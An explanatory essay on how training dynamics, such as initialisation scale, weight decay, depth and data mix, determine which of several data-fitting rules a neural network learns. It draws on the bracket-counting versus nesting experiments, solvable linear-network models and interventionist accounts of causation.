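# Dynamical explanations of which behaviour a neural network learns

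## What is to be explained, and the terms needed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many weight settings can match the examples equally well but give different outputs on inputs the examples did not cover. A dynamical explanation explains the learned behaviour by how training changed the weights: where they started, which data influenced the changes, how large the steps were, and which other settings they could have reached. It answers the contrastive question of why training produced this behaviour rather than another that fits the data equally well.

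### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a network has to accept or reject strings of brackets after training on a million labelled strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built their main experiment on this task. For a string of $n$ brackets, let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols. Two rules then compete:

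- Equal count: accept the string if and only if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Proper nesting: accept it if and only if $o(n) = c(n)$ and, in addition, $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

| String | Equal count | Proper nesting |
|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept |
| `(()` | reject | reject |
| `))((` | accept | reject |

Every properly nested string has equal counts, so the rules disagree only about strings with equal counts but the brackets in a wrong order. Such strings are common, since only one in eleven strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets is properly nested. Li and colleagues left all of these strings out of training. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers used a thousand strings of the excluded kind to test which rule each network had learned. All the networks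 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds seen in training, but some accepted strings like `))((` and others rejected them. The networks thus differed in their out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour, which is what a network does on kinds of input absent from its training data.

Nesting and counting both give the correct answers on the training strings, so fit to the data cannot explain why one of these networks learned nesting rather than counting. The mix of training strings can still affect which rule a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, shifted the proportion of networks that learn each rule by reweighting the training strings and training again.

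### Training as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how the state changes over time. In training, the state is the list of all the network's weights, written $\theta$. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients that fix the rule. There is an architecture, meaning the form of the function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. There is a dataset, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a single number for how badly the network does on that dataset. And there is an update equation, which in its simplest form, gradient descent, reads

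$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

In words, the new weights are the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew. Subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. If the steps become infinitely small, the weights move continuously, following $d\theta/dt = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Theorists call this gradient flow and often prefer it because it is easier to solve.

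A model with one weight shows how such a rule can lead to one solution rather than another. Take the function $f(x) = w^x$ and a single training example, with input 2 and correct output 1. Both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ fit the example, but on input 3 they give different answers, 1 and −1. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{4}(w^2-1)^2$, so the gradient is $w^3 - w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a starting weight of 0.1 moves to 0.1099 after one step and eventually approaches 1. A starting weight of −0.1 takes the same steps with the opposite sign and approaches −1. The example, loss and learning rate are the same in both cases, so the sign of the starting weight determines the answer on input 3.

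Real networks have thousands to billions of weights. Their starting values, called the initialisation, are usually random and so vary between runs. The order of the data also varies, and it affects the path the weights take because each step normally uses only a small batch of examples. A seed is a number that fixes such random choices. Li and colleagues used five seeds for the initial weights and, separately, three for the order of the data, so they could change one while keeping the other fixed.

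Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a study of networks trained on bracket languages, expresses it as a penalty added to the loss, $\lambda \|\theta\|^2/2$, where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, this penalty multiplies every weight by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at each step, in addition to the usual update. Weights therefore drift towards zero unless fitting the data keeps them large.

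The training trajectory is the sequence of weight settings from initialisation to the end of training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment along it. A solution is a weight setting, or a region of weight settings, that fits the training data. Much research on language models looks only at the last checkpoint. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that this checkpoint reveals little about how the model arrived at those weights.

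### Why known equations do not make the outcome predictable

Researchers write the update equation for training themselves and can record every weight at every step. Few sciences have this much access to the systems they study. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than to anything hidden, because the updates are nonlinear and a great many weights interact. Anyone can find the outcome of a particular run by carrying it out, but that doesn't predict the outcome in advance.

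Small differences in a network's weights can also change where training ends. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) treated training as one map applied repeatedly to the weights, with the batches and all other randomness fixed in advance, so that the final weights depend only on the starting ones. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made a copy, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both to the end under identical conditions. Early in training, changing a single weight slightly reliably made the two networks diverge. The loss rose to a barrier along the straight line between their final weights, a sign that they had settled in separate low-loss regions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable.

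But this result concerns weights and internal representations, and it leaves open how much the copies' behaviour differs on new kinds of input. Two networks can sit in separate regions and compute exactly the same function, for instance if they differ only in the order of their neurons. So although forecasting the final weights from the first steps looks nearly hopeless, it may be possible to forecast which of two rules a network will learn, or at least how often it will learn each. Some coarse outcomes are already predictable. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that laboratories forecast a language model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget, and they would like the same done for capabilities and biases.

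Even a perfect derivation "in principle" would leave out which factors the result depends on. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory of how electrons behave. He lacked an account of the factors on which superconductivity depends, which Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later supplied. A training script has much the same limitation as Feynman's theory. Running it again reproduces the network but does not show what would have had to be different to produce another one.

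### How a network computes, and how it came to be that way

Biderman and colleagues separate the question "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" The first usually calls for a mechanistic explanation, which Millière and Buckner define in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* as one that identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation gives rise to the phenomenon. They stress that a network's complete formula, written out as one composite function, would not provide such an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look instead for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

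In the bracket task the networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, components that control how much each position in the input contributes to the computation at another position. Li and colleagues found heads whose attention separates the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all the others, and those are precisely the positions at which the nesting condition fails. A mechanistic answer to "why does this network reject `))((`?" could then run as follows: a head marks the violation, and the later computation turns the mark into a rejection. Whether that is true of a given network is a matter for intervention, for example disabling the head and checking whether the answer changes. (Li and colleagues did so, and some heads of this kind turned out to work against the nesting rule.)

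A dynamical answer need not mention heads. In the same experiments, for example, weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting, and one- and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting. This is about as minimal as a dynamical answer gets, since it gives only a training setting and the direction in which the outcome moves. A fuller answer would give equations for how the setting changes the trajectory to favour one solution, as the one-weight example does for the starting sign. A dynamical answer and an answer that cites heads can both be true of the same network, because they answer different questions, although philosophers dispute whether an account without parts explains anything or only describes it.

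### What it takes to be a difference-maker

The claim that weight decay or the starting weights "made the difference" is causal, and Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes it precise. On his definition, $X$ causes $Y$ in background circumstances $B$ if and only if some intervention that changed $X$ from one value to another would change $Y$ from one value to another. Woodward calls such an $X$ a difference-maker for $Y$. In the bracket task, $X$ could be the strength of weight decay, $Y$ the rule the network learns, and $B$ everything else about the run.

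Not every change to $X$ counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* attributes to Woodward a version of the conditions with four requirements. The intervention must be the only thing that sets $X$. It must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, it must not have a cause that affects $Y$ by such a route, and it must leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were. Training experiments can satisfy these conditions more easily than most experiments, because the experimenter sets $X$ directly. They can still change two possible causes together. If one seed governs both the initial weights and the order of the data, changing the seed changes both. A larger dataset also means more training steps if training passes through it the same number of times.

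Since outcomes vary from seed to seed, most claims of this kind concern frequencies. For random outcomes the Encyclopedia entry suggests defining the causal effect as a difference between expected values,

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x_1), B] \;-\; E[Y \mid do(X = x_2), B]$$

where $do(X = x_1)$ means that an intervention sets $X$ to $x_1$. If $Y$ is 1 for a network that learns nesting and 0 for any other, the effect is just the share of runs that learn nesting under one setting minus the share under the other. Averaging over seeds is a choice, as Biderman and colleagues point out: it treats whatever is peculiar to a seed as noise instead of as part of the explanation. A researcher can also hold the seed fixed and ask what would have changed that particular run, which is a different question and may have a different answer.

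The definition is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A nudge to one weight early in training is a difference-maker for the region in which a network ends up, but it explains very little, since a nudge to some other weight might have done as well and nobody could have said beforehand where it would lead. Woodward himself regards the definition as a minimal condition and uses further criteria to rank the causal claims that meet it. For claims about which behaviour a network learns, his account suggests three checks:

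1. Changing the factor changes the outcome while the rest is held fixed.
2. The relation holds over a range of conditions, such as other seeds, network sizes and datasets. Woodward's word for this is stability.
3. A researcher can state and measure the factor without identifying components inside the network.

In the one-weight example, the starting sign changes the outcome, but its effect is stable only within a definite range. With a learning rate of 0.1, starting weights between 0 and about 3.3 all lead to 1, but a starting weight of 3.5 overshoots to about −0.44 on the first step and ends at −1. Under gradient flow, the weight cannot overshoot, so every positive start leads to 1. The effect of weight decay in the bracket task is less stable, because its direction depends on the number of layers. Weight decay is still a difference-maker, but a claim about its effect has to specify the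 network's depth.

The requirement to do without internal components draws on what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they can affect it in general but make no further difference once the higher-level factor is fixed. In a gas, for example, the positions and velocities of individual molecules make almost no difference to large-scale behaviour once the temperature and other thermodynamic variables are given. Woodward concedes that complete conditional irrelevance may not be common.

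Researchers can measure the learning rate, the total size of the weights and the proportion of a certain kind of string in the data without searching for circuits, but they can't measure the strength of a particular attention head that way. Even when a factor is easy to measure from outside, internal details can still affect the outcome. To establish conditional irrelevance, a researcher would have to hold the factor fixed, vary the internals, and find the same behaviour each time. The one-weight example meets that standard for positive starting weights below 3.3, where the exact value changes how long training takes but not which solution it reaches.

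## Solvable models of training: how starting weights and data select a solution

We can easily predict what the one-weight network $f(x) = w^x$ learns by using its update equation to work out where the weight ends up. Theorists can do the same for some networks with many weights, usually ones without nonlinear steps between layers. For these networks, they have formulas for what training produces, in what order, and from which starting weights.

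### Patterns that a network learns one after another

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices, it computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute any function that two can, but using two changes training because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these training dynamics exactly for a class of starting weights.

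They began with the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns, called modes. Each mode links one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, with a strength $s$. For example, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the first output is always three times the first input, and the second output always equals the second input. This dataset has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1.

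For a single mode, let $a$ be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The product $u = ab$ measures how far the network has learned the mode, and learning is complete when $u = s$. Under gradient flow the two weights follow

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start equal they stay equal, so that $a^2 = b^2 = u$, and the product rule gives

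$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u(s - u).$$

The factor $u$ keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor $s - u$ slows it again near the end. In between, $u$ rises quickly, so the learning curve has the shape of an S. Integrating from a starting value $u_0$ gives the time to reach any value $u$:

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{u\,(s - u_0)}{u_0\,(s - u)}.$$

Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which a mode is half learned, $(\tau/2s)\ln((s-u_0)/u_0)$. With $u_0 = 0.001$, the mode of strength 3 reaches this point after about $1.33\tau$ and the mode of strength 1 after about $3.45\tau$.

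If training stops at $2\tau$, the strong mode has reached 2.95 out of 3 and the weak mode only 0.05 out of 1. The network then responds to the input $(1, 0)$ with an output within 2% of the correct one, but hardly responds to $(0, 1)$. By $5\tau$ the weak mode has reached 0.96, so a network trained until then handles both inputs. The stopping time therefore makes a difference to which inputs the network handles, and a researcher can calculate this effect from $s$, $u_0$ and $\tau$ without examining any hidden neuron.

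The order in which the modes are learned depends on their starting values as well as their strengths. If the weak mode started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it would be half learned after $1.10\tau$, before the strong one. But the learning time depends only logarithmically on the starting value, so it takes a much larger starting value to make up for a modest difference in strength. Reducing both starting values to 0.000001 moves the half-learning times to $2.49\tau$ and $6.91\tau$. Smaller starting weights therefore slow learning and widen the gap between stages.

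A network stopped at $2\tau$ has left part of the data unfitted, so this isn't yet a case of two solutions that fit the data equally well. With longer training and enough hidden neurons, it will learn both modes. If the hidden layer is too narrow, the omission is permanent. Saxe and colleagues recount an earlier result that a network with $N$ hidden neurons ends up with the $N$ strongest modes. Every other resting point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some small change to the weights lowers the loss. With one hidden neuron, the network in the example would learn only the mode of strength 3.

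The exact solution requires squared-error loss, very small steps, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights arranged so that the modes don't interfere. To see how much these conditions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features, and a nonlinear network on the same task. The formula approximated both learning curves reasonably well, though they warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) relaxes the assumption of small, noiseless steps. It predicts when a four-layer linear network learns each mode under ordinary training with batches, using the time at which the batch noise should peak.

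### Starting scale and the choice between solutions

A genuine choice appears when the data leave some of the network's behaviour undetermined. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed perhaps the simplest model of this kind, a diagonal linear network. Its output is a weighted sum $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$, as in ordinary linear regression, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

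$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and changes the coefficients $\beta$ only through them. Every weight starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the squares cancel and the untrained network outputs zero on every input, for any $\alpha$.

Take a single training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and correct output 2. Any pair of coefficients with $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ fits it, which leaves a whole line of solutions. On the new input $(1, 0)$ the network outputs $\beta_1$, and the example does not determine that value. Let $r = 2 - \beta_1 - 2\beta_2$ be the remaining error and $r^2$ the loss. Gradient flow then gives

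$$\frac{dw_{+,i}}{dt} = 4\,r\,x_i\,w_{+,i}, \qquad \frac{dw_{-,i}}{dt} = -4\,r\,x_i\,w_{-,i}.$$

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so its path is an exponential. Subtracting the squares gives

$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(x_i \nu), \qquad \nu = 8\int r\,dt.$$

The function $\sinh z = (\exp(z) - \exp(-z))/2$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is small and grows exponentially when $z$ is large. Training ends when $\nu$ reaches the value at which the coefficients fit the example.

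If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny $\nu$ is enough. The curve is nearly straight there, so $\beta_2$ grows twice as fast as $\beta_1$ and training ends near $(0.4, 0.8)$. Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squares. If $\alpha$ is small, $\nu$ has to become large. Then $\beta_2$ grows like $\exp(2\nu)$ and $\beta_1$ only like $\exp(\nu)$, so $\beta_2$ closes the error while $\beta_1$ has hardly moved. Training ends near $(0, 1)$, which has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses just one of the two input features. Solving for $\nu$ at four starting scales gives:

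| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Solution $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ | Output on $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |

Every row has the same data, architecture, final loss and outputs before training. Only the scale of the starting weights varies, so the scale causes the learned solutions to differ.

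Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version. Whenever gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the fitting coefficients that minimise

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

For large $\alpha$ this quantity is proportional to the sum of squares, and for small $\alpha$ it approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values. Under the theorem, training finds the solution nearest to the starting weights at both extremes of $\alpha$, but a different solution at intermediate values.

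The size of the starting weights matters most when there are many features and few examples. If the true rule uses only $k$ of $d$ features, a network with small starting weights needs on the order of $k \log d$ examples to find it, while one with large starting weights needs on the order of $d$, even though it fits far smaller training sets perfectly. Getting the full benefit may require extremely small starting weights, exponentially small for some problems with two-layer networks, and training from such weights is slow. With three or more layers, the weights don't need to be nearly as small.

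Researchers call training from a large start "lazy", or the kernel regime. The weights change so little relative to their size that the network behaves as if it were linear in them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

When training barely moves the weights, the gradients at the starting weights $\theta_0$ act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much the network uses each one. In "rich" training, the weights move far enough for the features to change. Simon and colleagues show the difference by repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although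 the loss still fell. Multiplying the output has the same effect here as rescaling the starting weights.

Very wide networks often train lazily. Early work attributed this to width itself, but Woodworth and colleagues found that in one wide linear model, lazy training depends on the scale of the initial outputs times the square root of the width. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that a network of finite width can train lazily and an infinitely wide one can avoid it, depending on how the weights start.

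The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter in lazy training. If the weights for the first feature start twice as large as those for the second, the solution to the example in the large-scale limit moves from $(0.4, 0.8)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, so the output on $(1, 0)$ rises from 0.4 to 1. In the small-scale limit, that output stays at 0. This is a case of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, since the other details of the starting weights make no difference to the outcome once their overall scale is small enough.

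Nonlinear networks show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using many different scales of starting weights. Every run reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images the error was about 1.4% for small scales and about 2.4% for large ones. But the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each scale, so the learning rate could also explain the difference. A deeper network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, showed similar behaviour with a single learning rate. These tests all used new images of the same kind as the training images. An experiment with one-dimensional inputs is more relevant to out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour. Networks with small starting weights joined the training points with nearly straight lines, while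 those with large starting weights learned smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative scale of the layers.

Among the weights that produce a given $\beta$, the smallest possible sum of squares is $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2|$, so weight decay pushes towards the same kind of solution as small starting weights. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses a network that starts with large weights and has weight decay of strength $\lambda$. The network first fits the data lazily, within a time proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and then moves abruptly to a sparse solution at about $t = 2\log(\alpha)/\lambda$. The paper connects this late switch with grokking. The starting scale then affects how long the lazy solution lasts, but not which solution the network finally reaches. A claim that initialisation scale selects the solution therefore has to specify the weight decay and the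 length of training.

### Pathways that race to fit the same data

In larger networks the competitors can be whole routes from input to output. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied these routes by adding gates to deep linear networks. A gate switches part of the network on or off for each example. The active part is linear, but the switching lets the whole network compute nonlinear functions. The researchers set the gates as part of the dataset, and training changed only the weights.

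Their main task has $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output. In the version with MNIST digits, each image appears in one of $M$ rotations, and the network must answer in one of $M$ codes, each a reshuffling of the labels. Training pairs each rotation with only some of the codes. A network could fit this data with a separate pathway for each pair of rotation and code. It could also map a digit to the same internal representation whatever its rotation, then translate that representation into the required code. Both solutions reach zero training error, but only the shared representation gives correct answers for pairs left out of training.

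To compare the speeds, suppose that training covers all the pairs and that $P$ of them run through the same hidden layer. Write $B_1$ for the strength of the outer layers' weights on one mode and $B_2$ for the hidden layer's. Then

$$\tau \frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\, R\, B_1 B_2, \qquad \tau \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\, R\, B_1^2$$

where $R = S - D\,B_1^2 B_2$ is the remaining error, and $S$ and $D$ come from the correlations in the data. With $M = 10$ and a dedicated pathway for each pair ($P = 1$), both leading factors are 0.01. With full sharing ($P = 100$) they are 0.1 and 1. A shared weight learns faster because it receives an error signal from every pair that uses it. And since all the pathways contribute to the same output, the fastest one removes the error before the others have grown much.

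The shared solution's advantage shrinks when training covers fewer pairs. In simulations with $M = 10$, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training included about 40% of the pairs, and they then handled the remaining pairs as well. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold with 10,000 pairs on MNIST and 1,600 on CIFAR-10. The fraction of pairs in training therefore affects behaviour on the others, and a researcher can set it without knowing the network's internals. The outcome also depended on the scale of the starting weights. When these were large, networks fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on the untrained ones, because each kind of input kept its own random representation.

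These tests are not fully independent of the theory. Although the images were realistic, the networks were still gated linear ones, and their gates already specified which rotation and which code applied. The direct comparison with an ordinary nonlinear network used a much smaller problem, XOR, in which the correct output is positive if exactly one of two inputs is on. The gated model's loss closely followed that of a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit in effect sets its own gate, but the paper's equations do not determine which gates will form.

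*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) addresses that gap. For a task in which the right answer depends on context, it identifies a gated linear network that reproduces the ReLU network's loss and outputs throughout training. This gated network learns faster than any other that the ReLU network could implement. Its pathways serve several contexts at once, and a model built with a separate pathway for each context did not match the ReLU network's loss. So learning speed can explain the gates as well as the weights, at least for this task.

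### How one feature can starve another

In the diagonal network that started small, $\beta_1$ stayed near zero because $\beta_2$ had removed the error they shared. Something similar can happen in classification, where it is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) then developed a theory of it for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

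Under cross-entropy with two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to about 0.0067 at $m = 5$. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label, and that the network has reached $m = 5$ using colour alone. The gradient for learning shape is then about 75 times weaker than it was at $m = 0$, although shape is as informative as before.

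Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden neurons to classify points in a plane. In one version of the data, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. This time the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back.

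Their formal result covers a narrower case. They assume lazy training, two classes and two features with a weak coupling between them. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the features' strengths in the data, with $s_1$ the larger, and let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training. They prove that

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening the first feature reduces what the network finally learns about the second.

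The theorem concerns where training ends. In the lazy regime with weight decay, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient flow reaches it from any starting weights. The outcome therefore depends on the strengths of the features. The idea that one feature is learned first and uses up the gradient is an interpretation, which the proof doesn't establish. The theorem also applies to lazy training, whereas the neural race's bias towards shared representations appeared only outside it. Although both theories describe competition for a limited error signal, one can't simply combine their results.

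The theory suggested an intervention called spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}\|^2$, which cancels the term that couples the features. On CIFAR-10, networks with and without the output penalty both reached 99.9% training accuracy and about 93% accuracy on ordinary test images. But on test images altered slightly to mislead each network, accuracy was 67.7% with the penalty and 30.1% without it.

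A second experiment looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Pezeshki and colleagues coloured MNIST digits so that colour predicted the label in training but mostly predicted the wrong label in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the spectral decoupling penalty. Both networks had learned the colour cue, since both scored 9.4% when colour was the only cue available. The network trained with the penalty relied on colour less confidently, so shape could outweigh it. However, that network also fitted the training data less closely (70.0% against 91.1%), and the researchers chose its settings using the test condition. In a separate task, recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, a modified version of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training images, from 40% to 83%.

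### Simplicity bias as an order of learning

Many researchers call the general pattern a simplicity bias, meaning that networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier can account for most of what a nonlinear network has learned early in training. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with two features, either of which was enough to classify it. One feature needed a single threshold, and the other required dividing the inputs into three slabs. The networks relied on the single-threshold feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

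The solvable models offer a reason for this order. A network that starts near zero stays close to a saddle point for a while, escapes by learning one component of the task, then slows again near the next saddle point, and so on. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists it among the proposed mechanisms for simplicity bias across architectures. But "simple" has a specific meaning in these models. A deep linear network first learns the components with the strongest correlations, while in the neural race the components shared by the most tasks come first. These may not match what a person would call the simpler rule.

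A rival explanation maklittle use of trajectories. Simple functions may correspond to more weight settings than complicated ones do, so that even a random search would usually find them. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the main evidence, from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training data would produce each function. These frequencies correlated well with how often ordinary training found the same functions. If that held generally, the architecture would explain most of why a network learns a particular function, and the path of training would explain little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the diagonal network reaches different solutions from different starting scales with the same architecture. Still, evidence for a dynamical explanation has to come from changing the start,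 the step size or the length of training and seeing a different outcome, because a simple outcome alone is not enough.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression to explain how the amount of data affects which solution a network learns. A solution's total length is the length of its rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels, and an ideal compressor chooses the solution with the shortest total. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter total after roughly 1,900 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order an ideal compressor would. If the shortcut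 is right on every training example, however, it needs no corrections, so by the same arithmetic no amount of data would favour the complex rule.

### The distance from practice

One objection to these models is that practical networks are nonlinear and are trained on correlated inputs with noisy, finite steps. Finite steps could change the outcome even in the one-weight example. More broadly, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* argues that noisy, finite steps can erase structure that comes from the initial weights, while training close to gradient flow may preserve it. If so, results like Woodworth and colleagues' could overstate how much the starting scale matters in practice.

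Simon and colleagues reply that other sciences have learned a lot from equally artificial cases. Physicists study the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom because they can solve them, then use what they learn to understand systems they can't solve. In the same way, researchers can use deep linear networks to learn which phenomena to look for in realistic training. Several of these phenomena do appear there, including long plateaus with sudden improvements, a strong dependence on initialisation, and the early learning of simple functions. Some departures from the ideal case also strengthen the predicted tendency to learn a few components at a time, namely small starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay. Lazy training may also be less artificial than it sounds, as some recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to it during fine-tuning, the further training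 that adapts a finished model to a task.

Lazy models do not learn new features, and they often overestimate how much data a network needs. Some models are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but each covers only part of what happens in training, and no common framework connects them.

The reply is convincing for qualitative claims, such as that smaller starting weights favour solutions with fewer active features. Researchers have changed the starting scale in nonlinear networks and seen effects in the predicted direction. The reply is much weaker for forecasts about a particular network. The half-learning time depends on a mode's strength, which researchers can calculate from the data only because a mode is a linear pattern. Counting brackets and checking their nesting are not linear patterns, and researchers cannot yet use theory or data to assign each a strength $s$ that would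 predict which one a transformer will learn first.

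## Counting or nesting: experiments where two rules fit the same training data

When researchers can't predict the outcome from theory, they can train many networks, changing one setting at a time, and record how often each outcome appears. Li and colleagues did this with 270 small transformers on the bracket task.

### What 270 networks learned

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 networks, one for every pairing of the five weight seeds with the three data-order seeds. A one-layer network had about 53,000 weights and a three-layer network about 153,000. The million strings in each run were 200,000 distinct strings repeated five times.

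OOD accuracy here is the share of the thousand excluded strings that a network rejects. A network that only counts accepts them all and scores 0%, while one that checks nesting perfectly scores 100%. A third rule, which nobody had built into the task, also appeared. It accepts a string if the first symbol is an opening bracket.

| Layers (90 networks each) | Counting exactly (0%) | Judging by first symbol (about 55%) | Close to nesting (90% or more) |
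|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, because the networks' judgements on individual strings form distinct clusters. The clusters are fairly loose, though. Roughly 130 of the 180 deeper networks ended with an OOD accuracy between 10% and 90%, and only three networks rejected all thousand strings. The rules describe the centres of the clusters better than they describe individual networks.

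Depth had a large effect on the tendency towards nesting, which rose from one layer to two and fell again at three. No one-layer network learned nesting. Among two-layer networks, only about 2% leaned towards counting, with an out-of-distribution accuracy below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, and 20 of them scored below 10%.

Weight decay made networks with the same settings behave more alike. It favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer networks, which fits poorly with the idea that it selects the simpler rule, since which rule is simpler would then have to change with depth. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect at any depth.

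Changing only the random seed for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, also often moved OOD accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and by over ninety in the most extreme cases. The two seeds had effects of similar size. A seed can change the outcome but, like a small change to a single weight early in training, it explains very little.

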